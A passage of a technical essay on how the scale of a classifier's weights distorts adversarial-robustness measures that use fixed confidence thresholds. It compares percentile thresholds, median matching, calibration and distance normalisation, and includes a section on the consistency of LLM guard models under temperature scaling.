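| B | (3.2, 3.2) | −3.2 | 3.9%, 96.1% | 2 |

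Raising the first feature of the input (0, 0.5) to 1 fools A. The score rises from −3 to 3, and the confidence in class +1 rises from 4.7% to 95.3%. Changing a single feature can't do this to B, because each of its weights is well below 5.889.

By these counts, A halved is the most robust, followed by B and then A. But A and A halved give every input the same label, so an attacker who wants to flip a label faces the same task with either. At the input (0, 0), for example, the straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.575 for both and 0.707 for B. By that measure B is more robust than A or A halved, and the same is true at (1, 1).

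Reducing A's weights and bias by just 16% is enough to change its input count from 1 to unreachable. Doubling B's weights and bias allows a single change to fool it, while halving them means that no number of changes can. Someone choosing the scales could therefore make either boundary look more robust.

The sorted sum does not in itself distort the comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of weight evenness that uses the same running totals but divides each by the total weight. Like the measure E that Demontis and colleagues use, it ignores the weight scale, so A and A halved both get 0.29. B gets the maximum of 1. The distortion arises when a sum that shrinks with the weights has to reach a fixed threshold.

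Distances behave the same way as counts. In the one-feature example, where the training points lie at −1 and +1, the distance between the points where confidence is 5% and 95% is 5.889 divided by the fitted weight.

| C | Distance from a training point to the boundary | Distance from 5% to 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7.47 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 0.589 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.0372 | 1 | 5.89 |
| 0.0021 | 1 | 58.9 |

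The distance between the thresholds grows fiftyfold, although the boundary doesn't move. In the last row, the attacker has to move the input almost 30 times the distance between the two groups of training points. Most of that path lies far outside the data, in a region irrelevant to the task. If the feature were limited to values between −1 and 1, the attack would barely succeed at C = 0.589, and the last two classifiers would count as impossible to fool.

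### The premises

Smith and colleagues say little about unreachable thresholds except that they make no sense as a sign of robustness.

1. Multiplying a classifier's weights and bias by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so it doesn't affect what an attacker must do to flip a label.
2. The same multiplication does affect what an attacker must do to get from 5% to 95% confidence. Halving the weights and bias doubles the distance and never lowers the input count.
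3. Strengthening the L2 penalty shortens the weights.
4. If two classifiers give every input the same label, they are equally robust.

A stronger penalty can therefore improve a classifier's result in a fixed-threshold test without making the classifier any more robust. The penalty can also turn the weight vector, which may make labels harder to flip, so some improvements may reflect greater robustness. A fixed-threshold test measures both effects together, and its result alone isn't enough to work out how much of the improvement came from each.

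The statements about scaling and the penalty are mathematical, but the claim that classifiers with identical labels are equally robust is a judgement about what robustness is for. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the traffic-light example, in which the car treats a 55% green and a 99% green differently although both have the same label. If confidence matters enough to motivate the approach, a classifier should arguably get some credit for being hard to make confident.

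### When the system itself has a fixed threshold

Suppose the car drives on only if its classifier is at least 95% confident that the light is green. This threshold is part of the car and stays the same when an engineer retrains the classifier. With A halved, confidence never exceeds 85.2%, so no sticker on a traffic light can make the car drive on, whereas A doesn't give this protection. For this car, the fixed-threshold test seems to have picked the right classifier.

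However, the car won't go at a real green light either. Let (0, 0) be an ordinary red light and (1, 1) an ordinary green one, neither tampered with. A is 97.1% confident in the green light and B is 96.1% confident, so the car drives on with either of them. Halving A protects the car only by keeping it from ever moving. In the one-feature example, a system with a 95% threshold would never act on any of the training points if it used either of the two most strongly regularised classifiers.

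Anyone who reports a fixed-threshold result therefore also has to report the share of clean inputs on which the system acts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this for every defence that may refuse to classify an input, and suggests plotting how clean accuracy falls as the refusal threshold changes. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that performance on clean inputs trades off against robustness to attack, whichever algorithm selects the inputs to refuse. A halved, with a 95% threshold, is at one extreme of this trade-off.

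An attacker may also want the classifier to reject an input. A sticker that triggers a rejection may make a self-driving car stop at a green light and cause a crash, without any confident misclassification. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) defines a total robust loss that counts both the misclassifications and the rejections an attacker causes. A separate function sets the penalty for each rejection, so a classifier that rejects everything scores poorly unless that penalty is zero.

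Another option is to fix the share of accepted inputs before measuring robustness. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set each network's threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean inputs it classifies correctly, then measure accuracy and robustness on the inputs it accepts. For a classifier with two classes, the scale of the scores then makes no difference. Halving the scores lowers every confidence above 50% but keeps the inputs in the same order, so the threshold drops too and the classifier accepts the same inputs. With its scores halved and a threshold of 81.3%, A accepts the same inputs as it does with its original scores and a threshold of 95%, and the same attacks fool it. The percentile thresholds that Smith and colleagues propose also come from each classifier's own scores.

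Low confidence does protect against attacks in the training method of Stutz and colleagues. During training, they attack images by looking for the change that makes the network most confident in a wrong class. The network learns to spread its confidence more evenly over all the classes as the change gets larger, while staying confident on clean images. A threshold can then separate clean images from attacked ones because confidence drops mainly on the attacked images. Shrinking a linear classifier's weights and bias lowers its confidence on clean and attacked inputs alike, so it does nothing to separate them.

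As the objection shows, a fixed threshold can be the right test for one finished system whose threshold nobody will change. Comparing classifiers is different because whoever deploys one can usually choose a threshold to suit it. The halved version of A would behave exactly like A at a threshold of 81.3%. If it is left at 95%, the difference in behaviour comes from the choice of threshold, but a fixed-threshold test attributes it to the classifier.

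### Fixed confidence bins in guard models

Fixed thresholds also determine which inputs count as confident. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used fixed thresholds to study guard models, classifiers that check whether a language model's replies are safe. They rephrased each reply in several ways that kept its meaning, and counted a label flip if the guard's probability that the reply was safe crossed 50% for at least one rephrasing. They reported the flip rates in three bins, based on the probability the guard gave the original reply: unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and safe (0.75 or more).

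Pinneri and Louizos then applied temperature scaling to six guard models, which divides every score by a single number, the temperature. They used labelled validation data to choose a temperature that made the stated confidences match the actual accuracy. Temperature scaling affects a guard model in the same way that shrinking the weights and bias affects a linear classifier. It changed none of the labels, and the flip rates also stayed the same when the replies were split at 50%. For the larger ShieldGemma model, those rates were 59.38% below the line and 1.09% above it. The flip rates in the three bins changed in all six models. The table gives them in per cent, before and after scaling.

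| Guard model | Temperature | Unsafe bin | Ambiguous bin | Safe bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 5.00 | 75.00 → 56.25 | 76.92 → 47.25 | 0.80 → 0.26 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 5.00 | 50.00 → 28.57 | 83.33 → 32.31 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5.00 | 53.12 → 0.00 | 51.35 → 3.00 | 0.49 → 0.00 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 5.00 | 38.90 → 0.00 | 50.00 → 3.22 | 0.58 → 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 1.13 | 35.71 → 42.86 | 48.58 → 64.20 | 0.77 → 0.91 |
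| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.96 | 60.00 → 63.64 | 23.55 → 37.34 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

With a temperature of 5, a reply stays in the safe bin only if its original odds of being safe were at least 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Replies with original probabilities between 0.4% and 99.6% fall in the ambiguous bin. That bin now includes replies that the guard had confidently called safe, and since these rarely flip, its flip rate drops sharply. Averaged over the three bins, the rate for the larger ShieldGemma model fell from 29.82% to 1.07%. Every rephrasing that flipped a label before scaling still flips it, although the averages alone make the guard look almost 28 times as consistent.

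In their main text, Pinneri and Louizos present the lower rates as evidence that better calibration improves consistency. In the appendix, however, they explain that temperature scaling only moves replies between bins and cannot address the inconsistency itself. The rates on either side of 50% did not change, which supports this explanation.

The Granite Guardian results are harder to explain. A temperature of 0.96 barely moves the bin edges. The edge at 0.75, for example, corresponds to an original probability of 0.742. The ambiguous rate could rise from 23.55% to 37.34% only if many replies had probabilities close to the edges, or if this part of the experiment used a different temperature.

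The rephrasings were not attacks, so these rates don't measure adversarial robustness, but they do show that the problem also occurs beyond linear classifiers with invented weights. Large differences in scale can also arise without anyone setting a temperature. According to *Caliber* (2026), the margin between the highest and second-highest scores on CIFAR-10 may be about ten times as large for the image classifier ResNet-50 as for the much smaller MobileNetV2. A score gap that is small for one network can therefore be large for the other.

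## Thresholds taken from percentiles of the training scores

Smith and colleagues still measure how hard it is to push an input's score from one threshold to another, but they take both thresholds from the classifier's scores on its training points. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the score of every training point.
2. Sort the scores and find their 5th and 95th percentiles. The difference between the two is the percentile gap.
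3. Find the most that changing each feature alone can move the score. For a linear classifier with features between 0 and 1, this is again its absolute weight.
4. Add up these amounts from the largest down, as with a fixed gap, until the total reaches the percentile gap. The number of features in the total is the input count.

The 5th percentile is the score that 5% of the training points fall below. It is unrelated to a confidence of 5%, because the logistic function may turn that score into almost any probability.

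In the 2019 version of the paper, Smith and colleagues work through an example with three features and 200 training points, half in each of two round clouds. The classifier is a Gaussian process, which computes an input's score as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, so its boundary can curve. The percentiles are −2.03 and +1.94, which correspond to confidences of 11.6% and 87.4%, and the gap between them is 3.97. Smith and colleagues calculate that changing two features can't move the score by more than 3.94, so an attacker has to change all three. If the gap were 0.04 smaller, this calculation would no longer rule out a two-feature attack, although the largest two-feature change in a million random trials was 3.49.

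The journal version proves a bound on how many features an attacker must change to move the score by any given amount. The percentiles are used only to choose that amount. Smith and colleagues describe them as "a heuristic to allow us to assess the classifier", and stress that the choice of thresholds doesn't affect the bound.

### Why the scale drops out

Multiply every score by a positive number a and add a constant c:

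s′(x) = a·s(x) + c

The training points stay in the same order, so the same points mark the percentiles. If their scores were q₅ and q₉₅, the new gap is

(a·q₉₅ + c) − (a·q₅ + c) = a(q₉₅ − q₅)

The constant cancels, and the gap is a times as large. The most that each feature can change the score is also a times as large. The k largest changes therefore add up to at least the new gap exactly when they added up to at least the old one, so the input count stays the same. The distance between the thresholds, which for a linear classifier is the gap divided by ‖w‖\*, also stays the same because the gap and ‖w‖\* are both multiplied by a.

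Suppose that (0.1, 0.1) is the 5th percentile training point for classifiers A, A halved and B, and that (0.9, 0.9) is the 95th.

| Classifier | Score at (0.1, 0.1) | Score at (0.9, 0.9) | Percentile gap | Input count | Input count with fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| A halved | −1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1 | unreachable |
| B | −2.56 | 2.56 | 5.12 | 2 | 2 |

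A's larger weight is 6, which exceeds its gap of 5.6, so an attacker needs only one change. Halving A gives a weight of 3 and a gap of 2.8, so one change is still enough. B's weights are both 3.2, so an attacker needs two changes. A and halved A now get the same result, as two classifiers with identical labels should, and B is more robust than either.

In the one-feature example, the training scores are −w and w, so the gap is 2w. The distance between the thresholds is therefore 2w/w = 2 at every C. With fixed thresholds, the distance ranged from 1.18 to 58.9.

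Unlike multiplying the scores, adding a constant to them moves the boundary, even though the constant cancels out of the gap. If A's bias were +1 instead of −3.5, its scores would run from 1 to 8 and it would assign every input to class +1. The percentile scores would be 1.7 and 7.3, and the gap would still be 5.6 with an input count of one, but an attack across that gap wouldn't cause any misclassification. The procedure therefore needs a check that the lower threshold falls on the −1 side of the boundary and the upper one on the +1 side.

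### Only the order of the scores matters

The result also holds for transformations that bend the scores. Let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, and replace each score s(x) by g(s(x)). The logistic function is one example, and so is raising a score to its fifth power. Let p be the training point at the 95th percentile. For any input x,

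g(s(x)) > g(s(p)) exactly when s(x) > s(p)

A strictly increasing transformation keeps the scores of all inputs in the same order, including those of the training points, so p is still the 95th percentile point. The set of inputs that score above p is therefore the same before and after the transformation, and so is the set that scores below the 5th percentile point. An attack has to start in one set and end in the other, so the same attacks succeed, with the same number of changed features and the same distances.

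The proof requires each threshold to be the score of an actual training point. Many programs instead interpolate between two neighbouring scores, and a nonlinear transformation of the scores can then move the threshold slightly relative to the inputs. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't cause this problem.

The proof also concerns the true number of changes, and the sum in step 4 is only a lower bound on that number. For example, raising all of B's scores to the fifth power moves the thresholds to ±2.56⁵, about ±110, so the gap becomes about 220. Changing one feature from 0 to 1 while the other equals 1 then takes the score from 0 to 3.2⁵, or about 336. Step 4 now gives an input count of one, which is still a valid lower bound but a looser one. An attacker still has to change two features, because no single change moves the score from below the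 lower threshold to above the upper one.

### Thresholds that real inputs reach

Another advantage of percentile thresholds over fixed ones is that some inputs always reach them. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use software to prove that no input change of a given size can alter any prediction made above a chosen confidence. They acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass this test vacuously, because it makes no predictions above that confidence. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, and so undesirable anyway. That may be a reason to reject the network, but it doesn't make the proof informative about robustness. A halved would pass at a threshold of 90% however easily an attacker could flip its labels, because its confidence never exceeds 85.2%.

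In practice, a confidence threshold can be so high that no valid input reaches it. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports the lowest confidence above which each network is robust, and marks whether any valid input can reach it. On Adult, a data set for predicting income from census records, no valid input could reach the threshold for larger input changes.

With percentile thresholds, an attacker who may change every feature can always turn the 5th percentile training point into the 95th percentile one. For a linear classifier, the percentile gap is the sum, over all features, of the weight times the difference between these two points. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed the total absolute weight of the features in which the points differ. The input count is therefore at most the number of those features, and "unreachable" is no longer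 a possible result.

### A different meaning of "confident"

The percentile procedure counts a prediction as confident if its score is as extreme as those of the most extreme training points, even if the classifier's confidence is low. In a supplementary experiment, Smith and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels and trained a Gaussian process classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The gap between the percentile thresholds was 0.532. If the thresholds were equally far from zero, they corresponded to confidences of about 43% and 57%.

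An attack that ends at 57% seems nearly harmless by the standard of the traffic-light example. It can still do damage if the deployer has set a low threshold to suit the classifier's scores. If the system's threshold can't change, the percentile gap may describe attacks that don't change what the system does.

As with fixed thresholds, the input count doesn't cover attacks that start from less confident predictions. With percentile thresholds, this excludes most ordinary inputs, because about 90% of training points score between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

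The procedure also assumes that the training scores are representative of the scores that ordinary inputs of both classes will get. Several common situations break this assumption, and each needs a different fix. Fixes below without a named source are inferred from how the procedure works, not from experiments.

### Unbalanced classes

Suppose 3% of the training points belong to class +1 and the classifier ranks all of them above every other point. The point at the 95th percentile then belongs to class −1, because class +1 fills only the top 3%.

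For example, suppose 970 negative points have scores spread evenly from −6 to −1, and 30 positive points have scores spread evenly from 1 to 3. The classifier labels every point correctly. The 5th percentile is −5.74 and the 95th is −1.10, so both thresholds are on the negative side. An attack could raise a point's score by 4.64, from the lower threshold to the upper one, and leave the classifier 75% confident in the original label.

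Taking percentiles within each class fixes this problem. When the two classes are the same size and every negative scores below every positive, the lowest 5% of all points are the lowest 10% of the negatives, and the highest 5% are the highest 10% of the positives. In that case, the 10th percentile of the negatives and the 90th percentile of the positives give the same thresholds as the original procedure. They also give sensible thresholds when the classes differ in size. Here the thresholds are −5.51 and 2.79, a gap of 8.30. If every weight were 1.5, the input count would rise from four to six.

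Scaling the scores or applying an increasing transformation doesn't change their order within a class, so both proofs still apply. The weakness of the repair is that a rare class may have few points. With 30 positives, for example, only three score above the 90th percentile.

The problem probably did not affect Smith and colleagues' spam experiments, where the larger class made up 60% of the data. Milder imbalance still makes the thresholds unequal. If a fifth of the points are positive and every positive scores above every negative, the 95th percentile overall is the 75th percentile of the positives, and the 5th percentile overall is about the 6th percentile of the negatives.

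### Overfitted classifiers

A classifier tends to give larger scores to the points it trained on than to new points from the same source, so the gap between percentiles of the training scores is wider than it would be on new data, which makes the classifier look harder to fool.

An example with 400 features shows how large the effect can be. The classes are two round clouds whose centres are μ and −μ, each 2 units from the origin, and every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses no bias, and its weights are the average of the training points after reversing the sign of those in class −1:

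w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

With equal classes, this is the direction that a strong L2 penalty produces. Averaged over the training points, the score on the correct side is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = w·w = ‖w‖²

For new points, the corresponding average is w·μ. The weight vector w is μ plus the average noise of the training points, and this average noise has a squared length of about 400/n. With n = 100, ‖w‖² is therefore about 4 + 4 = 8, while w·μ is about 4. Including the training points' noise in the weights doubles the average score of those points.

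The table compares this classifier with one trained on 10,000 points. The distances are those between the 5th and 95th percentile thresholds.

| Training points | Accuracy on new points | Distance, thresholds from training points | Distance, thresholds from new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The classifier with more data is more robust when judged by new points, but less robust when judged by training scores. The comparison on new points is better because the boundary of the classifier with more data is farther from the inputs it will receive. The average distance from a class centre to the boundary is 2.0 for that classifier and 1.4 for the one with less data.

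Taking the percentiles from held-out points, which the classifier didn't use in training, fixes this problem. It also leaves less data for training, which matters when there are only 100 points, as in several of the experiments by Smith and colleagues. Cross-validation reduces this loss. It splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains a classifier on the others and takes the thresholds from the part left out. Each part gives an input count, calculated with that classifier's weights, and the final result is the average of these counts. Pooling the raw scores from all the parts would be a mistake, because the classifiers' scores may be on different scales.

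### Classifiers close to chance

Any classifier whose scores vary has a percentile gap, even if its scores have little to do with the labels. The classifier for 3 × 3 digit images was right only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smith and colleagues nevertheless calculated that an attacker would have to change at least two pixels to cross its gap.

A less accurate classifier can look more robust than a perfect one. In one example, images have 64 independent pixels, each equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, and the correct label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. A perfect classifier can put all its weight on that pixel. Its percentile gap is then 0.9 times that weight, so the input count is one.

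Another classifier gives all 64 pixels weights of the same size v, with signs chosen by coin toss and the bias set so that half the images fall on each side of the boundary. It is right about 54% or 46% of the time, depending on the sign of the first weight. The standard deviation of its scores is v√(64/12), or 2.31v, and the percentile gap is about 7.6v. An attacker therefore needs at least eight changes, whatever the size of v.

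As a safeguard, Smith and colleagues plot accuracy beside the input count, showing how both change as the regularisation varies. Readers can then give little weight to a count from a classifier near chance, but they still have to judge how much accuracy an extra pixel is worth.

Using the 10th percentile of one class and the 90th of the other hardly helps, because the nearly random classifier still gets an input count of six or seven. Class medians work better because they lie only 0.5v apart for the nearly random classifier, which lowers its count to one. The perfect classifier still has a count of one. If the sign of the first weight is wrong, the medians are in the wrong order, which shows that the classifier is worse than guessing. Medians also describe attacks on more typical inputs, since half of each class lies at least as far from the other class as its median does.

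### Outliers and the choice of 5 and 95

Percentiles protect against a few extreme scores. Suppose 100 training scores are spaced evenly from −4.95 to 4.95, and the thresholds are the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest scores, which are 9.1 apart. If a corrupted input's score of 50 replaces the highest score, the thresholds stay 9.1 apart, but the distance from the lowest score to the highest grows from 9.9 to 54.95. If five such scores replace the five highest, however, the upper threshold becomes 50. Moving the percentiles inward, such as to the 10th and 90th, gives more protection.

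The choice of percentiles can also change which classifier ranks as more robust. For example, a classifier trained on balanced data might have 80% of each class 1 unit from its boundary and the other 20% 4 units away. A second classifier trained on the same data might have every point 2 units from its boundary. At the 5th and 95th percentiles, the thresholds are 8 units apart for the first classifier and 4 for the second, so the first ranks as more robust. At the 25th and 75th percentiles, they are 2 and 4 units apart, and the ranking reverses.

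Both pairs of percentiles are valid, the outer for describing attacks between extreme inputs and the inner for attacks between typical ones. Risse and colleagues faced a similar problem with attack limits and proposed plotting the error rate across all of them. Similarly, plotting the input count against the percentile shows whether one classifier is ahead at every percentile or only at the chosen pair.

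With few points, the percentiles are also imprecise. In a sample of 100, five points on average score above the true 95th percentile, but the number can easily range from one to nine by chance. The estimated threshold may therefore lie between about the true 91st and 99th percentiles. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range runs from 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Recalculating on random resamples of the points shows whether the input count is stable.

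### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes computes one score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Smith and colleagues limit their method to two classes because raising one class's score may not raise its probability if another class's score rises more. They suggest bounding the change in every class's score and then the resulting change in the softmax probabilities, but leave this to future work.

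Taking percentiles of the softmax probabilities would also bring back the problem of scale. Suppose there are three classes, and one input has scores of 2, 0 and 0 while another has 1.6, 0 and −10. Their highest probabilities are 78.7% and 83.2%, so the second input ranks higher. Doubling all the scores changes these probabilities to 96.5% and 96.1%, so the first input ranks higher. With more than two classes, a change of scale can therefore alter which training points count as the most confident.

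The measure used in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) avoids this problem. Its "class confidence" is a class's score minus the highest score of any other class, not a probability. Doubling all the scores doubles the class confidence of every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. The percentile procedure could therefore be extended to several classes by setting each class's threshold at a percentile of the class confidence among its own training points. An attack would succeed if it moved an input from above one class's threshold to above another's. The result wouldn't depend on the scale of the scores, though applying a nonlinear function to each class's score separately could still change it.

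Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the lowest class confidence above which a given change to the image can never alter the prediction, instead of using percentiles. The lower this bound is, the more robust the network. To make the bounds comparable, they divide each by the largest class confidence that any possible image can produce. The table shows their results for four networks that classify handwritten digits, when an attacker may brighten the whole image by up to 0.25. The last column gives the bound divided by the largest class confidence found in the actual data instead. These values are approximate because the published figures are averages over classes.

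| Neurons in network | Largest possible class confidence | Bound, % of largest possible | Largest in data, % of largest possible | Bound, % of largest in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 28 | 29 | 97 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 37–38 | 73 | 51–52 |
| 550 | 38.6 | 29–31 | 30 | 97–103 |
| 2,077 | 147 | 21–23 | 42 | 50–55 |

The largest possible class confidence varies by a factor of about 45 across the four networks, so comparing the raw bounds would be meaningless. The 100-neuron network, the only one trained on attacked images, looks the least robust when the bounds are divided by this maximum, but is among the two most robust when they are divided by the highest class confidence in the data. For the other two networks, the prediction is guaranteed only for images at or near that highest confidence.

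The difference arises because the largest possible value usually comes from an image that looks nothing like a digit. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include such images on purpose, since there is generally no formal description of which images are meaningful. Training points are a rough substitute for that description, and a high percentile of their scores would be less sensitive to one unusual image than the maximum in the last column.

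### Units and the attacker's range

The percentile gap corrects for the units of the score but not for the units of the inputs. The straight-line distance between the thresholds is 0.92 for A and 1.13 for B, so B looks more robust. If the first feature is recorded in units a tenth as large, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, its values run from 0 to 10. The feature's weight must then fall to a tenth, to 0.6 for A and 0.32 for B, to give every input the same score as before. The distances become 4.80 for A and 1.59 for B, so A now looks more robust, although neither classifier has changed its labels or its scores.

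The input count doesn't have this problem, provided that step 3 multiplies each weight by the feature's range. For A, 0.6 × 10 is still 6, so the count is still one. But a classifier retrained on the rescaled data may have a different boundary, because the L2 penalty is lower for the smaller weight that the new units require.

The count depends on how far the attacker can move each feature. Smith and colleagues assume that all features lie between 0 and 1, both before and after an attack, and note that rescaling the data can achieve this. That works for pixels, whose brightness has fixed limits. But the number of times a word appears in an email has no upper limit, so an analyst might rescale it by the largest count in the training data, which an attacker can exceed. If an attacker could raise B's features to 2 instead of 1, a single change would move the score by up to 6.4, which is more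 than the percentile gap of 5.12, so B's input count would fall from two to one.

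## Other ways to put classifiers on a common scale

Besides using percentile thresholds, one can keep the weight scale from affecting a comparison by ignoring confidence, rescaling it, or choosing the threshold differently. These methods all give the same result for A and A halved, but they measure different things.

To compare the methods, suppose the test inputs lie on the diagonal of the unit square, evenly spaced within each class. Class −1 runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2) and class +1 from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 1), so the middle inputs of the two classes are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). A, A halved and B all classify every input correctly. Distances below are L2 unless stated otherwise.

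### Distance to the boundary

The simplest method measures an input's distance from the boundary, |s(x)| / ‖w‖\*, and ignores confidence. The table gives these distances for the input (0.9, 0.9).

| Measure of the attack | A | A halved | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.800 |
| L2 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.566 |
| L∞ | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

B is 71% farther from its boundary than A in L1 and 23% farther in L2, but the distances are equal in L∞. An L∞ attacker lowers both features by the same amount, which moves the input down the diagonal to (0.5, 0.5), where the two boundaries cross. The tie depends on where the input lies. At (0.9, 0.5), the L∞ distance is 0.343 for A and 0.200 for B. Even with the weight scale removed, which classifier is more robust depends on the choice of norm and inputs.

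Boundary distance also leaves out the concern about confident errors that led Smith and colleagues to use thresholds.

### Distances normalised by the data

A boundary distance of 0.46 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the classes are. Megyeri divides the distance by √d, where d is the number of features, and calls the result the normalized distance. This is partly because the distance between classes tends to grow with √d, and partly because, for images, the normalized distance describes the sensitivity of each pixel regardless of resolution.

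One of Megyeri's artificial data sets shows the benefit of normalising distances. Its class centres are (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), which are √d apart for d features. A boundary halfway between them is 5 units from each centre with 100 features and 18 units with 1,296 features, but the normalised distance is 0.5 in both cases.

However, √d is only a stand-in for the distance between classes. Adding a black border that enlarges an image from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels doubles √d without moving the classes farther apart, so the normalised distance halves. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) avoids this by comparing the average boundary distance with κ, the average distance from a training point to the nearest training point of the opposite class. A classifier counts as not robust if its average boundary distance is much smaller than κ.

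If the inputs on the diagonal were also the training points, κ would be 0.99. The average boundary distance is 0.460 (46% of κ) for A and A halved, and 0.566 (57% of κ) for B. Dividing by √2 instead gives 0.325 and 0.400. Neither method can change the ranking on a single data set, because each divides every classifier's distance by the same number. Normalising by the data makes results comparable across data sets, not across classifiers as dividing by ‖w‖\* does.

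Distances between classes also show which attack limits are reasonable. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between two examples of different classes in several data sets, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Any classifier must give up some accuracy to gain robustness once the attack limit reaches half this distance, because an attacker can then reach the midpoint from both examples, and a classifier can give the midpoint only one label. Risse and colleagues instead place this threshold at the full distance. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, slightly more than the limit of 8/255 (0.031) common in tests on CIFAR-10.

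### Matching the median confidence

Tanay and Griffin compared confident adversarial examples for two neural networks trained with different amounts of regularisation. They set a temperature for each network so that its median confidence on the test set was 0.95, then changed each image until the network gave a chosen wrong class a probability of 0.95.

With two classes, this is a percentile threshold in another form. Let m be the median size of the score, ignoring its sign, over the test set. At temperature T, the median confidence is σ(m/T). Setting it to 0.95 gives

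m/T = 2.944, so T = m/2.944

The attack succeeds when the score for the wrong class, divided by T, reaches 2.944. Before the division, that score is

2.944 × T = m

The attacker therefore has to reach the median score size on the wrong side of the boundary. Using 0.80 for both the median and the target would give the same threshold, so the choice of 0.95 has no effect on a two-class classifier.

| Classifier | Median score size m | Temperature | Distance from (0.1, 0.1) to 95% confidence in class +1 |
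|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.80 | 0.951 | 0.92 |
| A halved | 1.40 | 0.475 | 0.92 |
| B | 2.56 | 0.869 | 1.13 |

Before this adjustment, A halved could not reach 95% confidence on any input. Its temperature is now half of A's, and the two classifiers give every input the same confidence.

Median matching differs from the percentile procedure of Smith and colleagues in three ways. It takes the scores from test data, so overfitting doesn't inflate them. The attack can start from any input, including one the classifier labels with low confidence. Its two thresholds, −m and +m, always lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

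This symmetry can cause problems when one class has larger absolute scores than the other. Suppose half the inputs have scores between −6 and −4 and the other half have scores between 1 and 2. The median absolute score is then about 3, so an attack on class −1 would have to produce a higher score than any genuine member of class +1 has. Using a separate median for each class would avoid this.

Median matching also works for networks with more than two classes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive number multiplies the temperature by the same number, so every probability stays the same, whereas percentiles of unadjusted softmax probabilities can change. But with several classes, the choice of 0.95 can affect the result, because the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others.

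### Calibrating before applying a threshold

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common way to approach this is temperature scaling, which Pinneri and Louizos used on guard models. The best temperature T is the one that gives the lowest logistic loss on labelled data held out from training,

Σ ln(1 + exp(−y s(x)/T))

The evaluator can then apply the same fixed threshold, such as 95%, to every classifier. Doubling a classifier's scores doubles the best T and leaves s(x)/T unchanged, so the weight scale doesn't affect which inputs pass the threshold.

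Calibration uses the labels, unlike percentiles and medians of the scores, so it removes low confidence that comes only from small weights but keeps low confidence that reflects a high error rate. A weak classifier that is well calibrated rarely reaches 95% confidence, because it is rarely right 95% of the time on any group of inputs. Percentile thresholds don't reflect this difference in accuracy, since about 5% of the training points score above the 95th percentile however accurate the classifier is.

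Suppose the held-out inputs for A, A halved and B are split equally between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), and a share q < 1 of each classifier's predictions is correct at each point. The best temperature for each classifier then makes its confidence at both points exactly q.

| Accuracy q | Temperatures for A, A halved and B | Highest confidence on any input | Distance from (0.1, 0.1) to 95% in class +1, A and A halved | The same distance, B |
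|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.27, 0.64, 1.17 | 94.0% | unreachable | unreachable |
| 97% | 0.81, 0.40, 0.74 | 98.7% | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| 99.9% | 0.41, 0.20, 0.37 | 99.98% | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The threshold is also unreachable at 90% accuracy, but halving the weights can't be the cause here. The data don't support 95% confidence at either point. A percentile threshold would give each classifier the same result in all three rows, because the rows differ only in their labels.

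The table also shows that the distances shrink as accuracy rises, although the boundaries never move. If a classifier is perfectly accurate on held-out data, no positive temperature is best, because every reduction lowers the loss further. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the distance between the 5% and 95% levels, which misleadingly makes a perfect classifier look completely fragile. Starting the attack from real inputs limits this effect, because the distance to the 95% level then cannot fall below the distance to the boundary.

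A classifier close to chance has the opposite problem. The earlier classifier gives 64 pixels equal weights with random signs. If the sign is right for the one pixel that determines the label, an image at the 95th percentile of the scores gets only about 59% confidence after calibration, which correctly reflects the classifier's low accuracy. But an attacker would have to change 63 of the 64 pixels to raise the confidence from 5% to 95%, compared with at least eight for the percentile gap. Calibration reveals the classifier's weakness only if the evaluator also reports how many clean inputs reach the threshold.

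Calibration also holds only for inputs like those in the held-out data. An attacker chooses inputs because the classifier gets them wrong, so 95% confidence on an attacked input doesn't mean the prediction has a 95% chance of being right.

### Setting the threshold by an acceptance rate

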